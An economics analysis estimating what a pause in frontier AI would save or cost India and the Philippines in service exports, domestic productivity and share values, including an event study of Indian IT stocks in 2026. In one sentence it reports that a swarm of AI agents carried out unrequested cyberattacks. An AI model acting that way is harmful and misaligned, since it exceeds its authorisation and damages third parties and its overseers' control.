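| 6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

By the sixth year, India and the Philippines lose as much as they would have without the pause. A temporary pause delays the loss, and the countries keep what they earn in the meantime. The total they keep would be the same whether better models caused the loss over two years or ten, as long as the pause delayed the whole process by one year. The countries would save $4 billion every year forever only if the pause were permanent or they used the time to find other exports.

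Faster adoption of existing models would reduce the savings. If the halt led clients to adopt today's models three months sooner, exporters would lose an extra quarter of $40 billion, or $10 billion, which is half of what the halt saved. A six-month speedup would eliminate the savings. If existing models can cause only a third of the loss, adoption would have to speed up by two years to cancel the benefit, which is hard to imagine during a one-year halt.

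### How large the losses could be

India's software exports and the Philippine outsourcing sector together earn about $244 billion a year, so a $60 billion loss would be a quarter of the total. Forecasts from brokers and industry groups are smaller. Motilal Oswal estimates that AI could eliminate 9–12% of Indian IT revenue over four years, which would be $18–24 billion if it applied to all of India's software exports. The Philippine industry's worst case for 2028 is $15.7 billion below its original target, and AI is only one of the reasons.

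Together these come to $34–40 billion at most, but they cover only the next few years, while *L* is the eventual loss. If AI reduced the two countries' exports by 2.5% a year, the midpoint of HCL's estimate for its own revenue, they would fall by a quarter in about eleven years. Some brokers expect no lasting loss because they think new AI work will outweigh the price cuts. If they are right, a pause would save nothing in the long run and might delay the new work.

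The best-known disaster scenario is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the investment newsletter Citrini Research in February 2026 and written as if it were a report from 2028. In it, AI coding agents cost so little that clients cancel their contracts with TCS, Infosys and Wipro, India's services surplus disappears and the rupee falls 18% in four months. Citrini said it was a scenario rather than a prediction.

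Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that companies usually adopt new technology slowly. It also argued that automation on that scale would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. Results since then are closer to the critics' view. India's exports grew by 12.8% in the year to March 2026, and the largest IT companies' revenue was still rising in September. A collapse in 2027 or 2028 is still possible, particularly if AI keeps improving at its current speed.

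The size of *L* also affects *g*. If today's models can remove $40 billion of exports, that amount stays the same however destructive later models turn out to be. If Citrini's story came true and India lost nearly all of its $204 billion, existing models would account for only a fifth of the loss, and a one-year delay would save more than $160 billion instead of $20 billion. An Indian official who believes Citrini therefore has a strong reason to want a pause, while one who believes the brokers has little reason to, even if they agree completely about what AI can do now.

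### From lost revenue to lost income

When a country loses export revenue, its income usually falls by a smaller amount. If the Ohio insurer drops an engineer in Bengaluru, it stops paying the supplier $50,000 a year. Of that, $25,000 was the engineer's salary, $15,000 covered offices, managers and salespeople, and $10,000 was profit. If the engineer then takes a $15,000 job with an Indian company, and other businesses pay $10,000 for the office space and the managers' time, India's income falls by $25,000, half the lost revenue. If foreigners owned the supplier, they would bear $10,000 of that loss, and India would lose $15,000 plus any tax on the profit.

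In that case, a pause that saved $20 billion of exports would save perhaps $6–10 billion of national income. The proportion would be higher in a sudden collapse, when hundreds of thousands of engineers would be looking for work at once, offices would sit empty, and restaurants and landlords in Bengaluru would lose customers. The loss of foreign currency is closer to the full $50,000, because an engineer's new job at an Indian company doesn't earn the dollars India needs to pay for imported oil.

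Extra time could be worth more than the export revenue it preserves. Suppose a software tester who earns $25,000 a year would earn $15,000 after a sudden dismissal, but $22,000 after retraining during a pause. Retraining would leave the tester $7,000 a year better off. If 100,000 people did this, they would earn an extra $700 million a year. The formula leaves out this gain, which would continue after the pause for as long as the new skills were useful.

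Retraining may not work well in practice. Workers would have to choose skills that the next models wouldn't also replace, and employers would have to pay for courses while business still looked good. Indian companies are already hiring for AI and security work while dismissing testers, which suggests that many testers haven't been able to move into those jobs.

Call centres could use the extra time from a pause even without retraining staff. A centre in Manila that loses 40% of its agents each year can shrink by that much without dismissing anyone, as long as it stops hiring. One more year might let it adjust to better AI entirely through attrition. School-leavers and graduates who would have taken those jobs would still have to find other work.

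### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, and that its current models remain on sale.

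In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, about 5–7% of the pause's length, because Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Applying this figure to Indian and Philippine exports is only an analogy, because the AI Futures Project was forecasting dangerous capabilities, and a model could learn to do a supplier's work much earlier or later than it became dangerous. If automation of exported work were delayed by the same 2–3 days, the formula with *L* at $60 billion would give savings of $110–165 million when *g* is two thirds and $220–330 million when *g* is one third. The highest figure is less than 0.2% of the two countries' annual exports.

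If clients got every improvement six weeks late, the savings would be $2.3–4.6 billion, which is a generous upper limit. It assumes that every other AI company would be delayed by six weeks too. If only Anthropic's next coding model is late, clients can buy one from OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period might matter more, because slower research could delay the models that clients buy later. Lifland estimates that applying the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60–90-day wait would delay it by about 3.5–5 months. White-collar automation is much more relevant to exporters than dangerous capabilities are.

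With *L* still at $60 billion, a four-week wait would save $1.5–3.1 billion and the longer wait $6–17 billion. These amounts are probably too low if the forecast is right, because AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would put far more than a quarter of these exports at risk. They are too high if only Anthropic follows the rule. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

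### Limits on using AI

A deployment limit could protect work that existing models can already do. Suppose a phone company's AI completes 45% of its calls, and the call centre it hires in Manila loses about $5 million of its $11 million in annual revenue. A training halt would restore none of that revenue, but a law requiring a person to answer every call could restore all of it if the phone company still hired people in Manila.

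A deployment limit covering all exported work would replace (1 − *g*) × *L* with *L* in the formula, so a one-year delay would save $60 billion, compared with $20 billion or $40 billion from a pause in training. A law applying only to American clients would cover a little over half of the two countries' exports and save about $34 billion.

That is still optimistic, because a law on software would be hard to enforce. Regulators could call a phone company to find out whether a person answers, but they would have much more trouble telling whether an engineer had used an open-weight model on a laptop to fix the claims software. If the law did work, engineers in Bengaluru would also lose their coding tools, and their employers would lose the new AI contracts that now make up for some of the price cuts.

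A deployment limit would also let AI companies keep training models. When it expired, clients could immediately start using models much better than the ones they had given up, and the work could disappear faster than if the law had never existed. A permanent law would avoid this, but American politicians who passed one to save jobs would probably want those jobs in the United States, which is the aim of the proposed cap on foreign call centres.

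## What exporting countries would give up under a pause

A pause in frontier AI would delay only those benefits India and the Philippines expect from AI that need better models than today's. These gains would come from installing new AI systems, higher productivity at home, investment in data centres and cheaper services. Most of the expected benefits would still be available, because a bank in Mumbai or a hospital in Cebu could keep using existing models.

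### Installing and running AI

Companies that buy AI usually need help to make it work. The brokerage Systematix expects large clients to keep paying IT suppliers to prepare data, connect AI to old systems and manage it afterwards, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms*. One growing type of work is forward-deployed engineering, in which engineers work closely with a client to fit AI to its business. Anthropic now competes for some of this work through Ode, a services company for mid-sized businesses, but it also works with Infosys and other suppliers to reach large businesses.

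Most of these jobs would survive a pause. The Ohio insurer's data needs the same cleaning whether or not a better model comes out next year. But some work depends directly on new models. A halt in training could end part of Tech Mahindra's work for AI developers within months. Clients also pay suppliers to test and adjust their systems when they switch models.

NITI Aayog expects India's technology services industry to earn $100–120 billion a year by 2035 from new markets, which include AI agents, software products, data infrastructure and customers within India. If half of that depends on AI, and a third of that half needs better models, about $18 billion a year would arrive late. A one-year delay would then cost $18 billion of revenue in total. Both shares are guesses, but the result is about as large as the lower estimate of what a one-year delay would save India in exports, $17 billion.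 (That is India's part of the $20 billion calculated for both countries.)

### Would clients stop waiting?

A slower cycle might help exporters by giving clients less reason to postpone projects. Suppose a new claims system costs $5 million and would be worth $1 million a year to the Ohio insurer. If the insurer expects better coding tools to cut the price by 30% within a year, waiting saves $1.5 million and costs only $1 million, so it waits. If a pause means the price will fall by only 10%, waiting saves $500,000, which is less than the $1 million it costs, so the insurer orders now. The supplier in Bengaluru gets the contract a year earlier and at a higher price.

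However, fewer new models also mean fewer projects. Another insurer might be willing to pay at most $4 million for the same system. It would order once better tools lowered the price to $3.5 million, but during a pause it would order nothing. A short pause would delay that contract and a permanent one would eliminate it, so the argument about postponed spending works best for a short pause. The savings formula also already includes some of the benefit, because the price in the first example is higher only because AI deflation arrives later.

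There is little direct evidence that clients are waiting for better models. HCL and the Philippine industry association have reported that clients are making decisions more slowly, but trade policy and a weak economy could explain that.

Clients that stopped waiting would also install more AI agents in their call centres. Firms in Bengaluru might win contracts to install the agents, while call centres in Manila lost work to them. A three-month speedup could cost India and the Philippines $10 billion in exports, which is probably more than the extra installation work would bring in.

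### Productivity at home

The largest official estimate comes from *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), by the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog. It projects that India's GDP will reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 if the economy grows by 5.7% a year, and $8.3 trillion if it grows by 8%. Faster adoption of AI would add $500–600 billion, about a third of the $1.7 trillion difference. AI in research and development would account for at least another 20–30% of it, or $340–510 billion.

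NITI Aayog based the adoption figure on a model from the consulting firm McKinsey that covers about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. The model estimates how much work AI and robots could take over by 2035 and assumes that displaced workers find new jobs in the same sector. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each add $10,000 of value a year, and machines take over a tenth of the work. The model moves ten workers to other manufacturing jobs, where they are as productive as before or up to 20% less so, and total output rises by $80,000–100,000. If half of them found no work, the gain would be half as large. The model therefore leaves out the unemployment that a pause would delay, for example among software testers in Bengaluru.

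The projection also counts both "currently demonstrated technologies" and their expected development, without separating the two. A pause would affect only the expected development. The 5.7% baseline looks low, since Bloomberg Economics forecasts growth of 6.9% this year. At that rate, India would close about half of the gap to $8.3 trillion without additional growth from AI.

Tom Orlik, chief economist at Bloomberg Economics, thinks AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to India's annual growth if it makes workers more productive rather than replacing them (Business Standard, 2026, *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India*). Ten years of that would raise GDP by about 9%, close to NITI Aayog's figure. Cognizant's estimate is far lower, at $28–84 billion a year under what it considers realistic adoption (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually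 to India's GDP*), even though the company sells AI services and so has an incentive to estimate high.

Public First's *Unlocking the Philippines' AI era* (2026) estimates that AI could raise the country's national output by 7%. BusinessWorld reported an earlier, higher figure from the Philippine planning agency. The table uses Public First's exchange rate of about 58 pesos to the dollar.

| Source of estimate | Gain | Assumption |
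|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog, India | $500–600 billion in 2035 | Technology keeps improving, and displaced workers find jobs in the same sector |
| Bloomberg Economics, India | Up to 0.9 points of growth a year | AI mostly helps workers |
| Cognizant, India | $28–84 billion a year | "Realistic" adoption |
| Public First, Philippines | ₱1.8 trillion ($31 billion) | AI spreads through the whole economy |
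| Planning agency, Philippines | ₱2.6 trillion ($45 billion) a year | Domestic businesses adopt AI |

Today's models could probably deliver most of these gains. Public First's *The Philippines AI opportunity* said that "today's AI technologies" would make about 37% of Filipino workers significantly more productive, and models have improved since then. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found productivity gains of 10–65% on tasks such as coding and writing. Most of those experiments used models much weaker than those now on sale.

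Farming would benefit least from better models. AI could add about ₱120 billion ($2 billion) to Philippine agricultural productivity by 2035 through satellite images, weather forecasts and farm sensors, according to Google and Public First figures reported by the Philippine bank Metrobank. A more capable chatbot would add little to these tools. Gambacorta and colleagues rank agriculture as the industry least exposed to generative AI, and Orlik also expects little immediate effect on Indian farms.

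Government offices could save time with existing models too. Google and Public First estimate a 5% gain in public-sector efficiency from streamlining repetitive tasks. Health care may need better models more, because a nurse in a village clinic can't safely rely on an AI that often makes mistakes if no doctor is there to catch them. An AI tutor needs to explain fractions well in Odia or Cebuano to be useful, but India could train better models for its own languages during a pause, as long as they didn't exceed the frontier. The government's IndiaAI Mission funds language models and AI for farms, hospitals and schools. NITI Aayog's detailed chapters cover only banking, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and cars, so they reveal little about what patients or pupils would lose.

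Research probably depends most on better models. A model that can design a drug candidate may be worth far more to an Indian pharmaceutical company than one that summarises papers. If NITI Aayog's estimate of $340–510 billion is right, a delay in research could cost India more than a delay in ordinary office work. For the Philippines, Public First expects faster AI-assisted research to create only ₱56 billion (about $1 billion) by 2040.

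India and the Philippines could also gain a lot during a pause by getting better at using existing AI. Gambacorta and colleagues simulate AI's effect on GDP in 70 countries over a decade. If poorer countries stay behind in skills, digital infrastructure and institutions, AI raises GDP by over 2 percentage points more in rich countries than in poorer ones. If poorer countries close half their gap with the United States, the difference falls below 1 point. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends investing in people's ability to learn and adapt technology, not only in access to it.

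### Data centres and AI companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised about $54 billion for AI and data centres in India, or roughly $11 billion a year over five years. Google's share is $15 billion and Microsoft's is $17.5 billion. Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) puts Amazon's spending on AI and cloud infrastructure at a little over $21 billion, out of $48 billion it plans to invest in India. A brokerage report described in *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) gives a higher total of $80.5 billion because it counts all $48 billion.

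Indian companies also plan to build data centres. Compute Forecast's *Data Centers Dominate India's ₹19.14 Trillion Private Investment Pipeline* (2026) counts 116 projects announced since April 2024, worth roughly $200 billion. That makes data centres the largest category of announced private investment, ahead of steel and renewable energy. But companies can cancel announced projects, and many of these would take years to build.

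Much of the money would go abroad anyway to pay for imported chips and equipment. If imports take 60% of the $11 billion, about $4.4 billion a year stays in India for construction, land, electricity and wages. If a one-year pause led the three American companies to postpone half their spending, India would receive about $2 billion of that income late.

A pause might postpone much less than the full data centre investment planned in India, because data centres also run existing models and ordinary cloud software. India is also giving foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. A halt in training would free chips in the United States, which could temporarily reduce the need for Indian capacity. The American bill to stop new data centre construction could instead send projects to India.

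A pause might also make it easier for other Indian businesses to raise money. Orlik told Business Standard that the American data centre boom is drawing capital from the rest of the world. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find a similar effect in a model of Asian economies, in which rich countries adopt AI early and grow faster, while poorer ones adopt it later and at first lose growth because capital becomes more expensive. If a pause reduced AI companies' demand for capital, an Indian company could borrow more cheaply to build a factory.

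Public First expects AI software, infrastructure and AI-enabled businesses to support 250,000 new jobs in the Philippines by 2035, equal to 13% of current IT-BPM employment. Even if a pause prevented all of these jobs, the loss would be small compared with the existing workforce. Many AI businesses could still sell products built on today's models. A pause might even benefit Indian and Filipino model developers by giving them time to catch up with the frontier.

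### Cheaper services

Indians and Filipinos can benefit from AI without using it, when it lowers the price of something they buy. *AI meets trade*, a study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, models this for rich countries and the G20, which includes India but not the Philippines. It combines estimates of AI's effect on individual tasks with forecasts of adoption and a model of world trade. In its central scenario, AI adds 0.1–0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still get cheaper imports, but the study warns that they need strong adoption at home to stay competitive.

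Falling software prices hurt India because it sells far more software than it buys. A 10% fall in the world price would cut the value of its $204 billion of exports by about $20 billion, unless clients bought more. India would also save 10% on its software imports, but it spends much less on those.

Most of India's gain would come from services that Indians sell one another. Finance, IT and professional services make up about 23% of the economy, according to Prokerala's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026). In a $4 trillion economy that is about $920 billion, of which perhaps $700 billion serves Indian customers. If AI cut the price of those services by 5%, Indian customers would save $35 billion a year. This saving is mostly the productivity gain passed on as lower prices, so adding it to the estimates in the table would count most of it twice.

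AI prices would also keep falling during a pause as existing models became cheaper to run. Public First expects AI agents that detect fraud to save Filipinos up to ₱110 billion ($1.9 billion) a year in scam losses. Better models might catch more scams, but a pause would also prevent scammers from using them.

### Who gains and who loses at home

The export sector brings in far more foreign money than its share of jobs would suggest.

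| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | about 1% | less than 4% |
| Size relative to GDP | about 7% | more than 8% |
| Share of export earnings | about a quarter | about a third |

The export shares are rough and exclude money sent home by workers abroad. India's gains are concentrated in a few places. Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, the states that contain Bengaluru and Chennai, account for over half of the country's IT and service exports, according to Kapoor and Zutshi of the Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian research group.

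Suppose automation forces 100,000 engineers in Bengaluru from jobs paying $25,000 a year into jobs paying $15,000. Together they lose $1 billion a year. If a fifth of that would have gone in tax, governments lose $200 million, and shops, restaurants and builders lose much of the rest. A bank that lends four times a borrower's salary would offer each engineer $60,000 for a flat instead of $100,000, so property prices would probably fall. Landlords and homeowners would lose money, while a nurse or driver who rents in the city might pay less. A pause would delay all of these effects, including any fall in rents.

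Lower service exports would also weaken the rupee. India imports most of its oil, which Bloomberg Economics expects to average about $95 a barrel in the six months to March 2027. If the rupee fell by 5%, oil would cost about 5% more in rupees, and even people outside the software industry would pay more for transport and food. But a clothing factory that sells to Europe would earn more rupees for each shirt, and a family in Kerala living on wages from Dubai would receive more rupees too. A weaker peso would also help the families of Filipinos who work abroad. By keeping these currencies stronger, a pause would help people who buy imports but hurt other exporters and families who rely on wages from abroad.

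Those who gain from better AI might also be fairly well off. Che and colleagues find that it favours highly skilled workers and older people who own assets, at the expense of the young, who depend on wages. Cucio and Hennig find that the workers most exposed to AI in the Philippines are young, urban, female, college-educated and well paid. Some of them would keep call-centre jobs because of a pause, while others would miss a pay rise that a better AI assistant might have brought. Any who lost their jobs might struggle to find others as good. *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (2025), by AMRO, a research organisation that monitors Asian economies, describes the country's manufacturing base as shallow.

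A pause could therefore help software workers and harm other people even if the country as a whole broke even. If India kept $7 billion of income in its technology sector, each of the sector's six million workers would gain nearly $1,200, while a $7 billion loss spread over 1.4 billion Indians would be $5 each. The loss could be much more serious, though, for someone waiting for a better medical AI.

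### When a pause would pay

The savings formula gives the export revenue that a pause would save as (1 − *g*) × *L* × *d*. Let *k* be the share of lost revenue that becomes lost national income. On the other side, let *B* be the income that AI would eventually add at home each year, *h* the share of it that existing models can deliver, and *t* the time by which a pause delays the rest. The country gains if:

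***k* × (1 − *g*) × *L* × *d* > (1 − *h*) × *B* × *t***

If a pause delays losses and gains equally, so that *d* = *t*, its length changes the size of the net gain or loss, but not whether there is a gain or a loss. The table shows how large *h* must be for India to break even. For *B*, it uses the midpoints of Cognizant's range ($56 billion) and NITI Aayog's ($550 billion). In the first two rows, *L* is $50 billion, India's part of the earlier $60 billion example, and *k* is 0.4. The last row assumes that AI would destroy all of India's software exports, and it sets *k* at 0.7 to reflect a sudden collapse.

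| Eventual export loss (*L*) | Share existing models can cause (*g*) | Income saved by a one-year delay | Break-even *h*, Cognizant | Break-even *h*, NITI Aayog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | two thirds | $7 billion | 88% | 99% |
| $50 billion | one third | $13 billion | 76% | 98% |
| $204 billion | one fifth | $114 billion | any | 79% |

If Cognizant's estimate is right, India might benefit slightly from a pause, because today's models could plausibly deliver 80–90% of such modest gains. If NITI Aayog's is right, India would almost certainly lose unless its exports were about to collapse. These figures leave out installation work. If a one-year delay reduced revenue from that work by $18 billion, India would lose about $7 billion of income, which would cancel the saving in the first row.

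For the Philippines, *L* would be about $10 billion and *B* would be $31 billion, using Public First's estimate. If *k* is 0.4, existing models would have to deliver 91–96% of the domestic gain for a pause to be worthwhile. They could do so if most of the gain comes from helping small businesses use ordinary AI tools. But foreign ownership of Philippine call centres lowers *k*, which makes a pause less worthwhile.

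A temporary pause looks better for exporting countries if AI companies make up the lost progress before those countries would have benefited from it. Orlik expects AI to take three to five years to raise productivity across India, because companies have to build it into their systems. If AI companies caught up two years after a one-year pause, a hospital that wasn't going to buy AI until 2031 would lose nothing. An American phone company that would have bought the better model at once would have kept its agents in Manila for another year.

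India's gains from using AI at home (*B*) and its losses in service exports (*L*) probably rise together. A model good enough to replace most of Bengaluru's engineers could also do a great deal for Indian factories and hospitals, so an official who expects exports to collapse can't assume that the gains at home will stay small. The case for a pause depends on how much of the gain would stay in India. If most of it went to American AI companies, *B* could stay small even as *L* became very large.

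## How share prices moved when AI leaders called for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies called for slower progress within hours of one another. Share prices in India, Europe and the United States moved before any company or government had slowed anything, so the moves reflect what investors expected a slowdown to do.

### From 12 to 17 September

On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wrote that slowing down might give safety work "an extra year or two", though progress would still seem fast.

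Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the same day, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year, citing safety.

On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3%, AMD's 4% and those of ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, lost 13%, but there was also a separate reason for its shares to fall, because OpenAI's decision not to go public makes the stake harder to sell. President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

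Indian exchanges were closed that Monday for the Hindu festival of Ganesh Chaturthi, so Business Standard's *Rising crude oil, yields sour Nifty; expiry auction adds the sting* (2026) compares Tuesday's losses with Friday's. Tuesday's prices in Mumbai therefore reflected three days of news, including Trump's response.

The Nifty IT index, which follows India's largest listed technology companies, had lost 21% since January. On Tuesday morning it rose as much as 5.06%, and every company in it gained, according to Business Standard's *Infosys, TCS to HCL Tech* (2026). The index closed at 29,555.3, up 2.19%, while the Nifty 50, the main index of large Indian companies, fell 1.19%.

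The rise recovered only about two thirds of what the IT index had lost in one day the week before. The index fell 3.24% on 9 September, when investors were worried about AI and American interest rates, according to Business Today's *Nifty IT tumbles 3%* (2026). Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, HCL Tech* (2026) reported that IT shares were the biggest losers in a rising market on Thursday morning, two days after the rally.

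### A rough event study

The 2.19% rise understates the reaction to the news if IT shares would otherwise have fallen with the rest of the market. Economists handle this problem with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, work out what it would have done on the day without the news, and call the difference the abnormal return:

**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

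Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its usual percentage change on a day when the market is flat.

DIPAM's *Market Monitor* (2026), a daily bulletin from the Indian government's investment department, lists closing prices for both indices. The bulletins, plus a broker's summary for one missing day, cover 21 trading days between 4 August and 8 September. The best-fit line for those days has a β of about 1.5 and an α of about −0.12, so on a day when the Nifty 50 falls 1.19%, the IT index would usually fall about 1.9%. It rose 2.19% instead, an abnormal return of about 4.1 percentage points.

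| Method | β | Expected change on 15 September | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days to 8 September | 1.5 | −1.9% | +4.1 points |
| The same days plus 9 September | 1.9 | −2.4% | +4.6 points |
| Assume IT shares move one for one with the market | 1 | −1.2% | +3.4 points |

The estimate of β is imprecise, because adding one bad day changes it a lot. The Nifty 50 also moved by less than 0.7% on each of the 21 days, so the fitted line may not hold for a fall of 1.19%. The abnormal return is probably between 3 and 5 percentage points.

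On a typical day in August, the line's estimate differed from the IT index's actual change by about 0.9 points. The 4.1-point gap is much larger, but August was a calm month, so this comparison may exaggerate how unusual the gap was. The next table uses the one-for-one method to compare 15 September with three other days in 2026.

| Date | Nifty IT | Nifty 50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −4.74% | −1.12% | −3.6 points |
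| 19 May | +3.23% | −0.14% | +3.4 points |
| 28 July | +3.32% | −0.04% | +3.4 points |
| 15 September | +2.19% | −1.19% | +3.4 points |

The February and July figures come from DIPAM and the May figures from Business Standard. By this measure, IT shares beat the market by as much on two earlier days as they did after the call for a slowdown. With a β of 1.5, their lead over the market was slightly larger in September, at 4.1 points against about 3.5 on each of the other two days. The reaction was real, but Indian IT shares make moves of this size every couple of months.

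### What else happened on 15 September

Tata news from the same day explains little of the rise in the IT index. Investors had heard that Tata Sons, the parent company of TCS, might list on the stock exchange, and shares in some Tata companies rose by as much as 20%. An event study can't separate two pieces of news that arrive on the same day, and TCS is one of the largest companies in the index, so the Tata news could have lifted all of it. But TCS gained only 2.28%, while Infosys, which isn't a Tata company, gained 3.8%.

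Oil is a more serious problem. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was above $106 a barrel, and Business Standard blames oil and high American bond yields for the fall in the wider market. Expensive oil hurts an Indian airline much more than a software company that earns dollars and buys little fuel. Infosys might therefore have fallen by less than the usual relationship predicts even if Amodei had written nothing, in which case 4.1 points is too high. High American interest rates have the opposite effect, since they were one of the worries behind the fall in IT shares on 9 September.

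Investors were also moving money out of expensive chip shares. Someone who sold Nvidia on Monday might have bought Infosys on Tuesday because it was cheap and tends to do well when AI shares do badly, without believing that a slowdown would bring Infosys any extra contracts. The call for a slowdown probably set off some of this selling, so better statistics would not separate this motive for buying Infosys from an expectation that it would win more business.

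Newspapers' explanations of daily moves are also unreliable. On 22 June the Nifty IT index rose 1.5% after a steep fall. Outlook Business' *Infosys, TCS, Coforge recover as investors buy the dip after Accenture shock* attributed the rise to bargain hunting, while EM360Tech linked it to Amodei's comments on the finances of AI infrastructure. Business Standard attributed the September rise mainly to the AI leaders' comments, which is more convincing because shares in every company in the index rose sharply when investors could first trade on the news.

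### February, October and December

If investors think better AI will hurt Indian IT companies, shares in those companies should rise on bad news about AI progress and fall on good news. The February sell-off, which followed a product launch by Anthropic, fits this. By 18 February the Nifty IT index had fallen 17% in a month, according to Business Standard, and by 24 February it was about 23% below its mid-January level. Citrini's scenario of a collapse in Indian IT also came out that month, and investors worldwide were selling software shares.

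The February losses were more than five times as large as the abnormal return in September. Investors evidently didn't think the call for a slowdown had removed most of the threat.

In the week to 16 October, the index rose by almost 12% while MSCI's index of global chip shares fell 7.2%, the widest lead for Indian IT on record. 凤凰网's *印度软件股一周暴涨12%，发生了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the fall in AI shares to slower revenue growth, worries about how companies would finance data centres, and the prospect of higher interest rates. There was also good news for Indian IT. HCL raised its sales forecast for the year, and Accenture, a large consulting and outsourcing company, predicted faster growth. There was no new call for a slowdown that week, but IT shares' gain was almost three times their gain relative to the market on 15 September.

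The October figures also show that the September gain disappeared in less than four weeks. The week ended with the index's highest close since 20 February, which puts it near 31,900, between the closes of 31,823 on 11 August and about 32,000 on 20 February. A rise of almost 12% to that level must have started near 28,500, below the 28,900 or so at which the index stood before Amodei's essay. By then, investors who had bought IT shares just before the September rally had lost money. Other news could have pushed the shares down in the meantime, but the call for a slowdown clearly hadn't led to a lasting recovery.

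Over the whole of October, Indian IT shares beat the Nifty 50 by 14 percentage points, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns puts Indian IT companies* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Shares in companies that supply the AI boom lagged the Nifty by 6 points, after beating it by 76 points in the first nine months of the year. Goldman Sachs attributes the change to investors moving out of markets that depend on AI.

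On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and the following afternoon the Nifty IT index was down more than 1%, according to Moneycontrol's *IT Stock* (2026). The fall is weak evidence against the idea that investors buy Indian IT shares on every sign of slower AI. One company's short delay would hardly affect Indian exports, so investors had good reason to ignore it, and AI shares were also recovering around the world that day.

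Three days later the pattern reversed. HCL rose 3.84% and Coforge 2.77% during trading, while Nasdaq futures fell sharply, as Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026) reported. On both days, investors seem more likely to have been switching between AI shares and Indian IT than judging how long a pause would last.

### How long a delay would justify the rise?

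The savings formula for exports also applies to a company's profits. In mid-October, shares in the Nifty IT index cost a little under 17 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year. At early September's lower prices, the ratio would have been about 15. At that ratio, a company expected to earn $100 million would have been worth about $1.5 billion, and an abnormal return of 4.1% would have added about $60 million to its value.

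Suppose better models would eventually cut the company's profits by half, or $50 million a year. Delaying that loss by one year saves about $50 million, so the rise makes sense if investors expected a delay of about 14 months. If better models would cut profits by only a quarter, the delay would have to be almost two and a half years. Both figures assume investors were certain a delay would happen. If they thought a delay was only 50% likely, they would have had to expect it to last twice as long.

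Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but he couldn't impose that on other AI companies, and Trump had already dismissed the idea. A rise of 4.1% therefore seems large for a delay alone, unless investors feared that AI would destroy most of the service exporters' profits. Some of the rise probably came from investors moving money out of chip shares or hoping that clients would stop postponing projects.

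### Analysts who expected a benefit, and those who didn't

Kunal Bajaj and Shreya Mehra of the brokerage Choice Institutional Equities expected slower AI development to help. They thought clients would worry less about buying technology that would soon be obsolete, and would spend more on security, installing AI and moving systems to the cloud. They called this "incrementally positive".

Ajit Mishra of Religare Broking, another brokerage, expected the effect on IT shares to be short-lived. He doubted that a slowdown could happen, because companies have already invested so much in AI. He also pointed out that Indian IT companies have built their own products and recent contracts around AI. The index had fallen by early October, which is closer to what Mishra predicted, although one month is too short to rule out the benefit Bajaj and Mehra had in mind.

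Analysts disagreed about the October rally too. Rajat Agarwal of the French bank Société Générale thought that foreign investors would turn to Indian IT if chip shares kept falling, and that this might end the long decline in the IT companies' valuations. Morgan Stanley saw nothing likely to lift Indian IT shares soon, even though they looked reasonably priced.

Anand Rathi, an Indian brokerage, is optimistic because it expects IT companies to earn money by fitting AI models into clients' existing systems, without having to pay for data centres themselves. If investors bought Infosys in October for this reason, they were betting on the spread of AI rather than a slowdown, and a pause could leave IT companies with less new AI to install.

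### Share prices and national income

Even a perfect measure of the market's reaction would cover only the expected profits of listed companies, and much of India's export revenue goes to other firms. A British bank's back office in Chennai has no share price of its own, so a slowdown could save hundreds of jobs there without moving the Nifty IT index.

Profits and pay can also move in opposite directions, since a supplier on a fixed-fee contract may make more profit when AI replaces its engineers. A pause that kept those engineers in work could help Bengaluru even if it lowered the supplier's share price.

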